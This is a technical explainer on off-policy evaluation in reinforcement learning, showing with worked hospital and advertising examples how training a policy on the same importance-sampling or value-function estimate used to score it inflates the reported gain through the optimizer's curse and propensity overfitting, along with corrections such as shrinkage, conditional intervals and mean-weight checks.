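# Training a policy on the same estimate that is used to score it

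## How a policy is scored from data that another policy produced

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one rule for making decisions would perform, using records of what happened under a different rule. Hospitals, advertisers and search companies hold many such records, and trying out a new rule on patients or customers can be expensive or dangerous. Researchers often train a new rule by searching for the one with the highest estimate, then publish that same estimate as the measure of how good the rule is. The published figure tends to be too high, because the search tends to select rules whose estimates err upwards.

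A hospital has records of past patients who had a dangerous infection. Each record contains the patient's condition, the treatment the doctors chose, and whether the patient lived. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, which here means each treatment for a patient in a given condition. The *reward* is a number for how well things went, say 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. The *true value* of a policy, written V, is the average reward it would earn if the hospital actually used it, so with this reward V is the survival rate. The doctors' habits are also a policy, even if nobody wrote it down. This policy is called the *logging policy* because it produced the records (it is called the *behaviour policy* in many papers).

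*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives health care as an example of a field where learning from old records may be the only option, because letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be unacceptable. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examines such a case using real patient data from 19,275 people in intensive care with sepsis. The policy chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours, and the reward comes only at the end, according to whether the patient lived.

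Each record shows the outcome of only one treatment, so nobody knows how the same patient would have fared on another. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe such data as biased and incomplete, because the actions that the old policy favoured appear too often and there is no feedback on the actions it did not take. A plain average of the rewards therefore estimates the value of the doctors' policy, even if the researcher wants to score a different one.

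### Reweighting the records

Plain importance sampling (IS) corrects the mix by counting some records more heavily than others. Write π for the new policy, π₀ for the logging policy, and sᵢ, aᵢ and rᵢ for the situation, action and reward in record i. The importance weight of the record is

wᵢ = π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | sᵢ)

and the estimate over n records is

IS = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ rᵢ

If the new policy would choose a treatment four times as often as the doctors did, each case with that treatment gets a weight of four. On average this correction is exact, because the doctors choose action a with probability π₀(a | s), and multiplying that by the weight π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) gives π(a | s), the probability under the new policy. When a hospital stay involves many decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step, and rᵢ is the total reward of the stay.

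For a policy fixed in advance, IS is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated datasets equals V. This requires that the doctors had some chance of choosing every treatment the new policy might choose, which is the minimum requirement for *overlap* between the two policies. The records must also contain whatever influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, as Gottesman and colleagues point out, so an analysis that leaves out severity can make a helpful treatment look harmful.

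Importance sampling (IS) also requires π₀, the action probabilities of the policy that produced the data, and doctors do not record theirs. Analysts then have to estimate π₀, which may make IS biased, as *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) notes. But estimating π₀ can also reduce error. In *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2019), Hanna, Niekum and Stone estimated π₀ from the same records they then reweighted. The result is biased, but it often had a lower mean squared error than IS with the true probabilities, because using the observed action frequencies corrects for some of the chance variation in which actions were taken.

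An example with five patient records is small enough to calculate by hand. All five patients are in the same condition. The doctors give treatment A with probability 0.8 and treatment B with probability 0.2, and the new policy swaps these probabilities.

| Patient | Treatment | Reward | Probability under the doctors | Probability under the new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
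| 2 | A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

The weighted rewards add up to 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 4 + 4 = 8.5, so IS = 8.5 / 5 = 1.7, a survival rate of 170 percent. The arithmetic is correct. The estimate is this high because treatment B appeared twice in five patients, when we would expect it once, and each appearance had a weight of 4. Other draws of five patients would give estimates that are far too low. Unbiasedness guarantees only that these errors cancel over all possible draws.

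Weighted importance sampling (WIS), also called self-normalised, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

WIS = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here WIS gives 8.5 / 8.75 = 0.97. Its estimate always stays within the range of the recorded rewards and varies much less from one dataset to the next than the IS estimate. WIS needs the same overlap and correct probabilities as IS, but it is biased even for a policy fixed in advance. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's reward, whatever the new policy is, so on average it equals the value of the *old* policy. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) describes this pattern for a weighted estimator of the same family, whose expected value moves from the old policy's value towards the new one's as records accumulate. An estimator that converges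 to the true value in the limit is called *consistent*.

How many records really carry such an estimate? The usual measure is the *effective sample size*,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which in the example is 8.75² / 32.19, or about 2.4. The five records do the work of roughly two and a half. If patient 5 had died, IS would have come out at 0.9 and WIS at 0.51. One death takes the WIS estimate from near-certain survival to a coin toss, while the ESS stays the same, because it depends on the weights alone.

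Real hospital data are much worse, since the ratios multiply. Stays in the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues last 13 four-hour intervals on average. A policy that gives each recorded action one and a half times the doctors' probability ends up with a weight of about 195 after 13 steps, and one that gives it half their probability ends up near 0.0001. A policy that always prescribes a single treatment for a given condition fares worse still, because one mismatch anywhere in the stay sets the weight to zero. Of 3,855 test patients, Gottesman and colleagues found on average 25 with a non-zero weight under their trained policy. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common choice kept only 167. (They call this count an effective sample size as well. It is an upper limit on the ESS defined above.)

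Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, had the same problem with only two decisions per patient. The study used the records of 44,894 Korean patients to train policies for choosing anti-clotting treatment after a stroke. The ESS for a trained policy was 0.21 percent of the patients, or about 94 people. Rhee attributes this to scarce treatments, such as anticoagulants alone, which doctors had prescribed to only 2.5 percent of patients. Because Rhee's threshold for trusting importance sampling is 10 percent, the study used a method without weights instead.

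### Learning a value function instead

That method is fitted Q evaluation (FQE), proposed in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019). It learns a function q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s if the new policy makes every later decision. The paper describes the procedure in terms of costs, but the steps below use rewards.

1. Start with an arbitrary function q̂₀.
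2. For every recorded step, with situation s, action a, reward r and next situation s′, compute a target y = r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) q̂ₖ₋₁(s′, a′). The discount γ is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less.
3. Fit a new function q̂ₖ that predicts y from s and a with the smallest squared error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times. The estimate is the average, over the patients' starting conditions, of Σₐ π(a | s) q̂_K(s, a).

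The second step takes the action the new policy would choose next and estimates its value with the current version of q̂. If the loop uses the highest-valued action instead, it trains a policy and is called fitted Q iteration. Training a policy and scoring it can therefore differ by a single operation.

FQE has no weights to multiply, so its estimates vary little from dataset to dataset, but they are generally biased, even for a policy fixed in advance. They are correct only if the chosen family of functions can represent the true value function and the records cover the situations and actions in question. Rhee lists the same assumption among the limits of the stroke study and could not rule out that it fails. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, object that the size of the bias is hard to work out from the data, which seems to me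 the most important complaint about regression estimates of this kind.

Methods that don't use importance weights still need the two policies to overlap. In a small simulation in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the error of FQE grew more when the policies were further apart than when the runs were longer. The logging policy took a certain action with probability 0.1. In ten-step runs, FQE's relative mean squared error was 0.0018 when the new policy took that action with probability 0.125, and 0.66 when the probability was 0.9. Lengthening the runs to a hundred steps while keeping the policies close together raised the error only to 0.06, although the largest possible importance weight was about the same as in the ten-step runs with the policies far apart.

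The *doubly robust* (DR) estimator combines the two approaches. It starts from the learned value function and uses importance weights to correct the function's mistakes on the recorded actions. For a single decision,

DR = (1/n) · Σ [ v̂(sᵢ) + wᵢ (rᵢ − q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ], where v̂(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) q̂(s, a)

For longer stays, the same correction applies at each step, from the last to the first, with rᵢ replaced by that step's reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step.

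Suppose a model fitted to earlier records predicts a survival rate of 0.6 under A and 0.7 under B. Using the model alone, the estimated value of the new policy is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.68. The five weighted prediction errors are 0.1, −0.15, 0.1, 1.2 and 1.2, which average 0.49. The doubly robust (DR) estimate is therefore 0.68 + 0.49 = 1.17.

| Estimator | If patient 5 lives | If patient 5 dies | Unbiased for a policy fixed in advance? |
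|---|---|---|---|
| IS | 1.70 | 0.90 | Yes, with overlap and correct probabilities |
| WIS | 0.97 | 0.51 | No, but the bias fades as records accumulate |
| Learned value function | 0.68 | 0.68 | No, unless the function happens to be right |
| DR | 1.17 | 0.37 | Yes, on the same terms as IS, if the function comes from separate data |

DR is called doubly robust because it can rely on either the probabilities or the value function. If the probabilities are right, DR is unbiased however poor the value function is. If they are wrong but the value function is good, the error still tends to be small. A good value function also usually gives DR lower variance than IS, but it can't remove the variance that comes from chance in the outcomes themselves, as Jiang and Li show. In the table, for example, one patient's death moves both DR and IS by 0.8.

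### Bias, sampling error and inflation

For any of these methods, write V̂(π) for the estimate of a policy's value. It splits into the truth and two kinds of error:

V̂(π) = V(π) + b(π) + e(π)

The *estimator bias* b(π) is the average error when the same calculation is repeated on fresh datasets of the same kind. The *sampling error* e(π) varies from one dataset to the next and averages to zero. Thomas and Brunskill use the standard result that the mean squared error equals the variance plus the square of the bias. A researcher may therefore prefer WIS to IS, because WIS adds a little bias but greatly reduces the variance. More records shrink the sampling error, but they don't remove the bias caused by a value function that cannot fit the truth or by weights based on a wrong estimate of how the doctors acted.

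Now training enters. Once researchers can evaluate any policy from the records, Levine and colleagues observe, they can in principle select the best performer. A training program computes V̂ for a great many candidates, usually by adjusting one policy in small steps, and keeps the candidate with the highest estimate. Call it π*. The researchers then report V̂(π*). The *inflation* of that report is

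V̂(π*) − V(π*) = b(π*) + e(π*)

Readers mostly care about the gain over current practice, V̂(π*) − V̂(π₀), and the estimate for the old policy, V̂(π₀), is much more reliable than the estimate for the new one. Because the old policy produced the data, all its weights equal 1, its ESS equals the full number of records, and IS and WIS both reduce to the plain average of the recorded rewards. Hanna and colleagues note that ordinary averaging is the special case of importance sampling in which the two policies are the same. Some sampling error remains, but with thousands of patients it is small. If both treatments in the example save 70 percent of patients, the standard error with 10,000 records and a single decision is about 0.5 percentage points for the doctors' policy and 1.3 for the new one, and the gap widens quickly as the number of decisions grows. Gottesman and colleagues saw the same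 contrast in the sepsis data, where they could estimate the value of the doctors' own policy with high confidence.

Almost the whole error therefore falls on the claimed gain:

reported gain ≈ true gain + inflation

A small error in a policy's estimated value can be a large error in its estimated gain, because gains are small compared with the values themselves. Suppose 70 percent of the doctors' patients survive, and the new policy would raise that to 71 percent but is estimated to reach 76. The estimated survival rate is too high by only about a fourteenth, but the reported gain is six points when the true gain is one.

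An unbiased estimator doesn't make the inflation zero on average, because unbiasedness applies to a policy fixed before anyone sees the data. The average in the definition runs over many datasets while π stays the same, but π* depends on the dataset. If the search covers every way of dividing patients between A and B, training on the records in the table picks the policy that gives B to everyone, with an IS estimate of 2.0. If patients 4 and 5 had both died, it would have picked the policy that gives A to everyone. Because the choice depends on chance variation in the data, e(π*) is positive on average even though e(π) averages to zero for each fixed policy. The expected shortfall of the chosen policy's true value from its estimate is called the *optimizer's curse*. A related fault, *propensity overfitting*, arises when training raises the estimate by changing the importance weights instead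 of choosing better actions.

Jiang and Li state that doubly robust (DR) and importance sampling (IS) estimates stay unbiased only if the policy does not depend on the records used to score it. Swaminathan and Joachims add that estimates vary more for policies far from the logging policy than for those close to it. A search for the highest estimate can therefore exploit chance errors most among the distant policies, about which the records provide the least information.

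## How choosing the highest estimate inflates it

Even with an estimator that is unbiased for every policy, the average inflation can never be negative, and the proof is short. Suppose researchers compare K policies and have an unbiased estimate V̂ₖ of each true value Vₖ. They choose the policy with the highest estimate. In any one dataset, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate of any particular policy k:

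maxⱼ V̂ⱼ ≥ V̂ₖ

Averaging both sides over many datasets turns the right-hand side into Vₖ, because V̂ₖ is unbiased. This holds for every k, including the policy that is truly best. Writing E for the average over datasets,

E[maxⱼ V̂ⱼ] ≥ maxₖ Vₖ

The chosen policy π* can't be worth more than the best one, so on average its estimate is at least as high as its own true value. The two averages are equal only if the best policy has the highest estimate in every dataset. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives essentially this proof, which makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, the number of records, or whether the errors are independent. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) applies the same point to off-policy estimates, where the highest estimate over all policies is too optimistic at any fixed sample size.

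The average inflation has two parts:

average inflation = (E[max V̂] − max V) + (max V − E[V(π*)])

The first bracket is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the value of the best policy. The second is the true value researchers lose by sometimes choosing a policy that is not the best.

### Close and distant candidates

The term "optimizer's curse" comes from Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, which is about business decisions. Their simplest case has three options, all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who trusts it will overestimate the chosen option's value by that amount on average.

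Disappointment is greatest when the options' true values are equal, because chance alone then decides which one is chosen. If the true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ, the best option is chosen more often as Δ grows, and the disappointment shrinks. The 2006 paper overstated how fast it shrinks. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) attributes the error to the simulation and gives new figures.

| Separation Δ, in standard errors | Expected disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected in 2007 | Chance of choosing the best option |
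|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The wrong figures closely match the first bracket of the formula above on its own. At a separation of 1.0, the winning estimate averages about 1.22, which is 0.22 more than the best option is worth. But the best option wins only 73 percent of the time, so the chosen option is worth about 0.68 on average, and the winning estimate exceeds that by about 0.54.

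Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) argue in *Inference on Winners* that the winner's curse can persist however large the sample. More records make any fixed gap between candidates larger relative to the standard error, but some candidates can still be close enough to leave the winner in doubt. Policy training produces such near-ties all the time because it compares policies that differ by one small adjustment.

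### More candidates

The largest chance error tends to grow with the number of candidates. If K policies have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard error σ, the average inflation is σ times a number that depends only on K.

| Candidates K | Average inflation, in standard errors | Upper bound √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
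| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The bound in the last column has a short proof, which *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) sets out. Let e₁, …, e_K be the errors and t any positive number. The exponential function curves upwards, so exp(t · E[max e]) is at most E[exp(t · max e)]. The largest of K positive numbers is at most their sum, and for a normal error with standard deviation σ, E[exp(t eₖ)] = exp(t²σ²/2). Together,

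exp(t · E[max e]) ≤ K · exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max e] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K). The proof does not assume that the errors are independent, so the bound also covers correlated errors.

The inflation grows slowly with K, the number of policies tried, but it is proportional to the standard error, which can be large. In the hospital example with 10,000 records, the standard error for the new policy was 1.3 percentage points. If researchers tried 1,000 policies with independent errors of that size, none better than the doctors' own, the winner would appear to save about 4.2 more patients in every hundred than the doctors do. A reader who doesn't know K can't correct for this. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, complain that reports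 of investment strategies tested on past prices rarely give the number of configurations tried.

### Candidates scored on the same records

When policies are scored on the same patients, the errors in their estimates are correlated. Two policies that treat almost everyone alike give almost the same weight to every record, so if unusually many patients survive by chance, both estimates rise. Smith and Winkler show how correlation affects the inflation using two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. The chosen option's estimate is right on average if the errors are always the same, and too high every time if they always have opposite signs.

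Suppose the errors of every pair of K candidates have correlation ρ. Each error then consists of a part that all candidates share and a separate part with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). The shared part moves every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which is highest, and it averages to zero over datasets. Only the separate parts therefore inflate the highest estimate. With 1,000 candidates, the average inflation falls from 3.24 standard errors when the errors are uncorrelated to about 1.0 when their correlation is 0.9.

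Correlation offers less protection against this inflation when the policy can choose separately for each kind of patient. Gelman (2026), in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, describes a decision-maker who picks the better-looking of two options in each of many groups and then averages the winning estimates. Suppose 10,000 patients fall equally into 100 conditions, and in each condition doctors gave treatment A to 50 patients and B to the other 50. Both treatments save 70 percent of patients in every condition. The survival rate observed for 50 patients has a standard error of about 6.5 points, and the higher of two such rates is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, or about 3.7 points. Averaging over the conditions doesn't reduce this error, because choosing the higher rate biases the estimate upward in every condition. The trained policy therefore appears to save nearly 74 percent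 of patients.

For a policy fixed in advance, the errors in the 100 conditions would largely cancel, and its standard error would be only 0.65 points. The inflation is more than five times that. The search covered 2¹⁰⁰ policies, although no program needs to list them to find the winner. (Q-learning also takes a maximum of noisy estimates at each step, which causes its *maximisation bias*.)

### Training by small steps

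Most training programs adjust numerical parameters by small steps in the direction that raises the estimate fastest. The possible policies then form a continuum, so their number K is infinite, and so is the bound σ√(2 ln K). The inflation can still be finite, because neighbouring policies have nearly equal errors.

*The Log S-fBM model* (2026), a statistical paper on random processes, proves a bound of this kind for normal errors along a line of length δ. The difference between the errors at any two points s and t must have a standard deviation of at most L|t − s|ᴴ, where L is a constant and H lies between 0 and 1. The expected maximum is then at most Lδᴴ times a constant that depends only on H. The method, called chaining, places a coarse grid on the line and repeatedly halves the spacing. Each halving doubles the number of points K, which raises √(2 ln K) only a little, while the differences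 between neighbours shrink by a factor of 2ᴴ. The grids' contributions therefore have a finite sum.

How large the inflation becomes depends on how many parameters training can adjust and how sharply the true value falls away from its peak. Take d parameters θ, measured from the best policy, and suppose that

V(θ) = V_best − (h/2)|θ|², and e(θ) = g · θ

Here h measures how sharply the true value falls from its maximum, V_best. The vector g is the slope of the sampling error e, and each of its d components has mean zero and standard deviation τ. With an unbiased estimator, training maximizes V + e and stops at θ = g/h, where the estimate is |g|²/2h above V_best and the true value is |g|²/2h below it. The inflation is the difference between them, |g|²/h, which averages dτ²/h. This average doubles if the number of parameters doubles, and halves if the number of records doubles, because τ² is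 inversely proportional to the number of records.

The same calculation describes how a training run progresses. Far from the best policy, the slope of the true value is steep, and most of the increase in the estimate is real improvement. Near the best policy, that slope is almost zero, so the steps follow the sampling error instead, and the estimate keeps rising while the true value begins to fall.

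### A thousand policies with biased estimates

Estimator bias can add to the inflation, and one source of that bias is an unrecorded cause of both treatment and outcome. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, construct two decision problems in which the same new policy has different values but the records have exactly the same distribution, so no number of records could show which value is correct.

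If the bias were the same for every policy, it would cancel out of the choice. Usually it differs between policies, and then choosing the highest estimate selects for it just as it selects for sampling error. Suppose there are 1,000 policies, and each score is the sum

V̂ₖ = Vₖ + bₖ + eₖ

of true value, estimator bias and sampling error. All three are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

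The variances add up to 3, so the scores have a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73. The highest of 1,000 independent normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages 3.24 × 1.73 = 5.6. The three parts have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so for any given total, the expected value of each part is a third of it. For the winner, that averages 1.87.

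| What researchers measure for the winner | Parts it contains | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the data used to choose it | V + b + e | 5.6 |
| Score on fresh data with the same estimator | V + b | 3.7 |
| True value | V | 1.9 |

Scoring the winner on fresh data replaces its lucky sampling error with a new one that averages zero, but leaves the bias unchanged, so it removes only half of the total inflation of 3.7. Collecting unlimited records before choosing wouldn't solve the problem either. With no sampling error, the winner would score 3.24 × √2 = 4.6, but its true value would be half of that, 2.3. The other 2.3 would be bias, up from 1.9, because with less noise the choice depends more on bias as well as on true value.

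### When the choice is still good

The winner in this example is worth 1.9, while a policy picked at random is worth 0 on average. Choosing by the estimate therefore helped a great deal, even though the estimate is three times the winner's true value. The truly best of the 1,000 policies is worth 3.24 on average, about 1.4 more than the winner.

A simple bound connects the quality of the choice to the size of the errors. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the truth, and let π° be the best policy. Then

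V(π*) ≥ V̂(π*) − ε ≥ V̂(π°) − ε ≥ V(π°) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because π* has the highest estimate. The chosen policy is therefore within 2ε of the best, and the inflation is at most ε. The loss reaches 2ε only if the best policy's estimate is too low by ε while a policy worth 2ε less has an estimate that is too high by ε. If every estimate is too high by five points, the reported value is inflated by five points, but the chosen policy is still the best.

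Gelman likewise says the curse lies in the overoptimistic estimate of value, not in the decision. A hospital that has to adopt one of several policies may do well to choose the one with the highest estimate. But to decide whether the improvement justifies the cost or risk of changing policy, it needs to know how large the gain is, and selection has inflated that estimate.

The guarantee also becomes weak when the list is long, because ε must be at least as large as the worst error on it. Among the 1,000 policies, the largest combined error is about 4.9 on average, so the bound allows a loss of nearly 10, while the average loss is 1.4.

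### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates before choosing. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how good such options usually are, and moves each estimate towards its mean. If the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and the estimate has an independent normal error with variance σ², the corrected estimate is

m + [v / (v + σ²)] · (V̂ − m)

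Shrinkage pulls noisy estimates further toward the average than precise ones, so it can change the ranking. Suppose policies save 70 percent of patients on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points across policies. Policy A has an estimate of 76 with a standard error of 1.3, and policy B has an estimate of 78 with a standard error of 6. Shrinkage lowers A to about 74.2 and B to about 70.8, so A becomes the better choice. If all the standard errors are equal, the order stays the same and only the reported values change.

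The correction needs no separate adjustment for the number of candidates. Andrews and colleagues explain that the data already determine which option won, so knowing the winner adds no information to an analysis that has used all the data. The correction works only on average under the chosen prior, and the corrected estimate may still be too high or too low for particular true values. Ben-Haim therefore asks where the necessary distributions are supposed to come from.

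One answer is *empirical Bayes*, which estimates the prior from the spread of many estimates. Andrews and colleagues tested it on data about children's later incomes in different American neighbourhoods. With a normal prior, it reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it, because the true effects were not normally distributed. In simulations based on the 50 largest commuting zones, the share of the method's intervals that contained the true value ranged from 1 percent to over 80 percent.

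Estimator bias also makes the winner's score harder to correct. In the example of the 1,000 policies, an analyst who knew all three variances would multiply the winner's score by 1/3 and get 1.9, the correct average. But an analyst normally knows only the sampling variance, which is 1. The scores have a variance of 3, and an analyst using empirical Bayes would attribute the remaining 2 to real differences between policies, because the scores alone can't distinguish a good policy from one that the estimator persistently overrates. The analyst would then multiply by 2/3 and get 3.7, the same as the score on fresh data.

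### Confidence intervals for a winner

Andrews and colleagues developed corrections that don't require a prior. Their example is JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for American school dropouts at 13 sites in the 1980s. The site in San Jose appeared to raise earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while effects elsewhere were small. The government then tried the San Jose model at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135.

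The optimizer's curse might explain this. If training had no effect at any site, the highest estimate would be too high unless all 13 estimates fell below zero, a 1 in 8,192 chance. In simulations with more realistic differences between sites, the highest estimate was too high nearly 90 percent of the time, and the median error was almost $2,000. Ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect less than 82 percent of the time.

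The *conditional* correction accounts for the fact that the winner's estimate must be higher than the runner-up's. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate. The method finds the true value for which the observed estimate would be the median of that cut-off distribution. If two policies score 76 and 75, each with a standard error of 1.3, the winner's corrected value is about 75.3. If the runner-up scored 75.9 instead, the corrected value would be about 64, because winning so narrowly is weak evidence of a high value. Whichever policy wins, the corrected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, but when the scores are close, the estimates are erratic and their intervals are very wide.

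*Projection* intervals are wide enough to cover all the candidates' true values at once, so they also cover the winner's. The *hybrid* method that Andrews and colleagues recommend uses the projection interval to limit how far the conditional correction can go. It guarantees coverage on average over the possible winners, a weaker guarantee than correct coverage for each one. In the neighbourhood data, the average estimated gain from moving to a selected area was 12.25 income percentiles before correction, 10.27 with the hybrid method and 8.19 with the conditional one. The average interval widths were 1.13, 3.58 and 21.46 percentiles, respectively.

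For JOBSTART, the conditional and hybrid corrections changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3, because the site was so far ahead of the others. Selection therefore can't account for the failed replication, and Andrews and colleagues conclude that the programme worked differently at the new sites. They had to reconstruct the standard errors from incomplete published results, but the standard errors would have to be at least 1.72 times as large to overturn this conclusion.

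Unlike sample splitting, these methods use all the data both to choose and to score. They are harder to apply to a trained policy, because they require the joint distribution of the errors for everything the search could have chosen. A policy trained by small steps also has no distinct runner-up, since its closest neighbours have almost the same estimate. The methods correct only for sampling error, so for the 1,000 policies they would estimate the winner's average score on fresh data, which is 3.7, rather than its true value of 1.9.

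## How a policy can raise its score through importance weights

With importance sampling, the size of a policy's chance error depends partly on the policy, because the policy determines the weights. Write S for the mean weight, (1/n) Σ wᵢ. Then

IS = S × WIS

WIS is a weighted average of the recorded rewards, so it rises only if the records with good outcomes get a larger share of the weight. S contains no rewards, so a program that maximises IS can also raise the score by giving more probability to the actions the logging policy took, whether or not they worked. In the five-patient example, the policy that gives treatment B to everyone has S = 2 and WIS = 1, so its IS estimate is 2, twice the highest possible survival rate.

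Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) named this fault *propensity overfitting* in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. A propensity is the probability with which the logging policy took an action. They illustrate the fault with an example in which the inflation has no upper limit. The version below uses rewards instead of losses.

### A policy that repeats the log

There are k possible inputs, such as kinds of visitor to a website, and k possible outputs, such as advertisements. Each input has one matching output. The reward is 2 for the matching output and 1 for any other. All inputs are equally common, and the logging policy picks outputs uniformly at random. The best policy always picks the match and has an expected reward of 2.

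Suppose the n records all have different inputs, as is likely if n is small enough relative to k. A policy can then repeat the logged output for every recorded input. It gives each of those outputs probability 1, while the logging policy gave it 1/k, so every weight equals k and

IS = (1/n) Σ k rᵢ ≥ k

With k = 100, the estimate is at least 100. The policy's true value is about 1.01, because a random output is the match only one time in a hundred.

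Repeated inputs lower the estimate, but it can still be far too high. If the log contains l distinct inputs, a policy can repeat one logged output for each of them and get an estimate of at least k·l/n. With k = 100 and 1,000 records, nearly every input appears in the log, so the estimate is at least 10, five times the best policy's true value.

The rewards in this example are deterministic. Datasets differ only in which inputs arrived and which outputs the logging policy drew, and that variation alone produces the inflation. Errors this large can't occur in ordinary supervised learning, where each record shows the correct answer. A model can still fit chance patterns, which Swaminathan and Joachims call *loss overfitting*, but its training score can't exceed the score of a perfect model.

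### Shifting the rewards

Subtracting 2 from every reward stops a policy from scoring well by repeating the log, but it still lets a policy score well by avoiding the log. The rewards become 0 for a match and −1 otherwise, so a policy that repeats the log gets a very low score. A policy that avoids every logged output has only zero weights, so its estimate is exactly 0. The best policy's estimate is also 0, so training does not favor the best policy over the one that avoids the log.

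The table shows one possible log with k = 100 and ten different inputs, where one of the ten logged outputs is the match. The true values are based on the original rewards.

| Policy | True value | Mean weight S | IS, rewards 2 and 1 | IS, rewards 1 and 0 | IS, rewards 0 and −1 | WIS, rewards 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the match | 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Repeats the log | 1.01 | 100 | 110 | 10 | −90 | 1.1 |
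| Avoids the log, never matches | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c to the true value of every policy, so it can't change which policy is best. But it adds c·S to the IS estimate, and S differs between policies, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. If we subtract 3 instead of 2, making all rewards negative, the best policy's estimate falls to −10 and the policy that avoids the log has the highest estimate.

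The zero point matters because outputs missing from the log add nothing to the sum, so IS in effect gives them a reward of zero. If zero is the best possible reward, a policy can get the best possible estimate by avoiding the logged outputs. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore recommended in their earlier paper, *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, rescaling rewards so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. IS then treats any probability that a policy places on missing outputs as if it earned the worst reward. In the table, this removes the advantage of repeating the log over picking the match, but the two policies still tie, with an estimate ten times the highest possible value.

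### The mean-weight check

For any policy fixed in advance, S averages exactly 1 if the logging policy had some chance of taking every action. In situation s, the average weight is

Σₐ π₀(a | s) · π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) = 1

A trained policy whose mean weight is far from 1 has probably gained its score through the weights. Swaminathan and Joachims argue that a large error in the mean weight suggests a large error in the importance sampling estimate, because weights and weighted rewards tend to rise and fall together. Checking the mean weight requires only the recorded actions and their probabilities.

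The standard error of the mean weight, S, indicates how far S is likely to fall from 1 by chance. In the hospital example where the new policy swaps the probabilities of A and B, the weights have a standard deviation of 1.5. With five records, S has a standard error of 0.67, so the observed value of 1.75 is unremarkable. With 10,000 records, the standard error is 0.015, and a mean weight of 1.1 would be more than six standard errors too high. The check is much weaker for long hospital stays, because the average of 1 then depends on rare stays with enormous weights, and most datasets contain none of them.

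A mean weight near 1 doesn't show that an estimate is right. With the log in the table, a policy could repeat the one matching output with probability 0.1 and otherwise choose only non-matching outputs that aren't in the log. Its weight on the matching record is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 and its other weights are zero, so the mean weight S is 1. IS and WIS both give 2, but the policy's true value is about 1.

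The effective sample size (ESS) does catch this case, because it equals 1. But only the other check catches the policy that repeats the whole log. All ten of that policy's weights are equal, so its ESS is 10, the highest possible value, even though its estimate is about a hundred times too high.

### Clipping

*Clipping* caps every weight at a constant M, so record i gets weight min(M, wᵢ). This prevents a single rare action from dominating the estimate. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible estimate is M.

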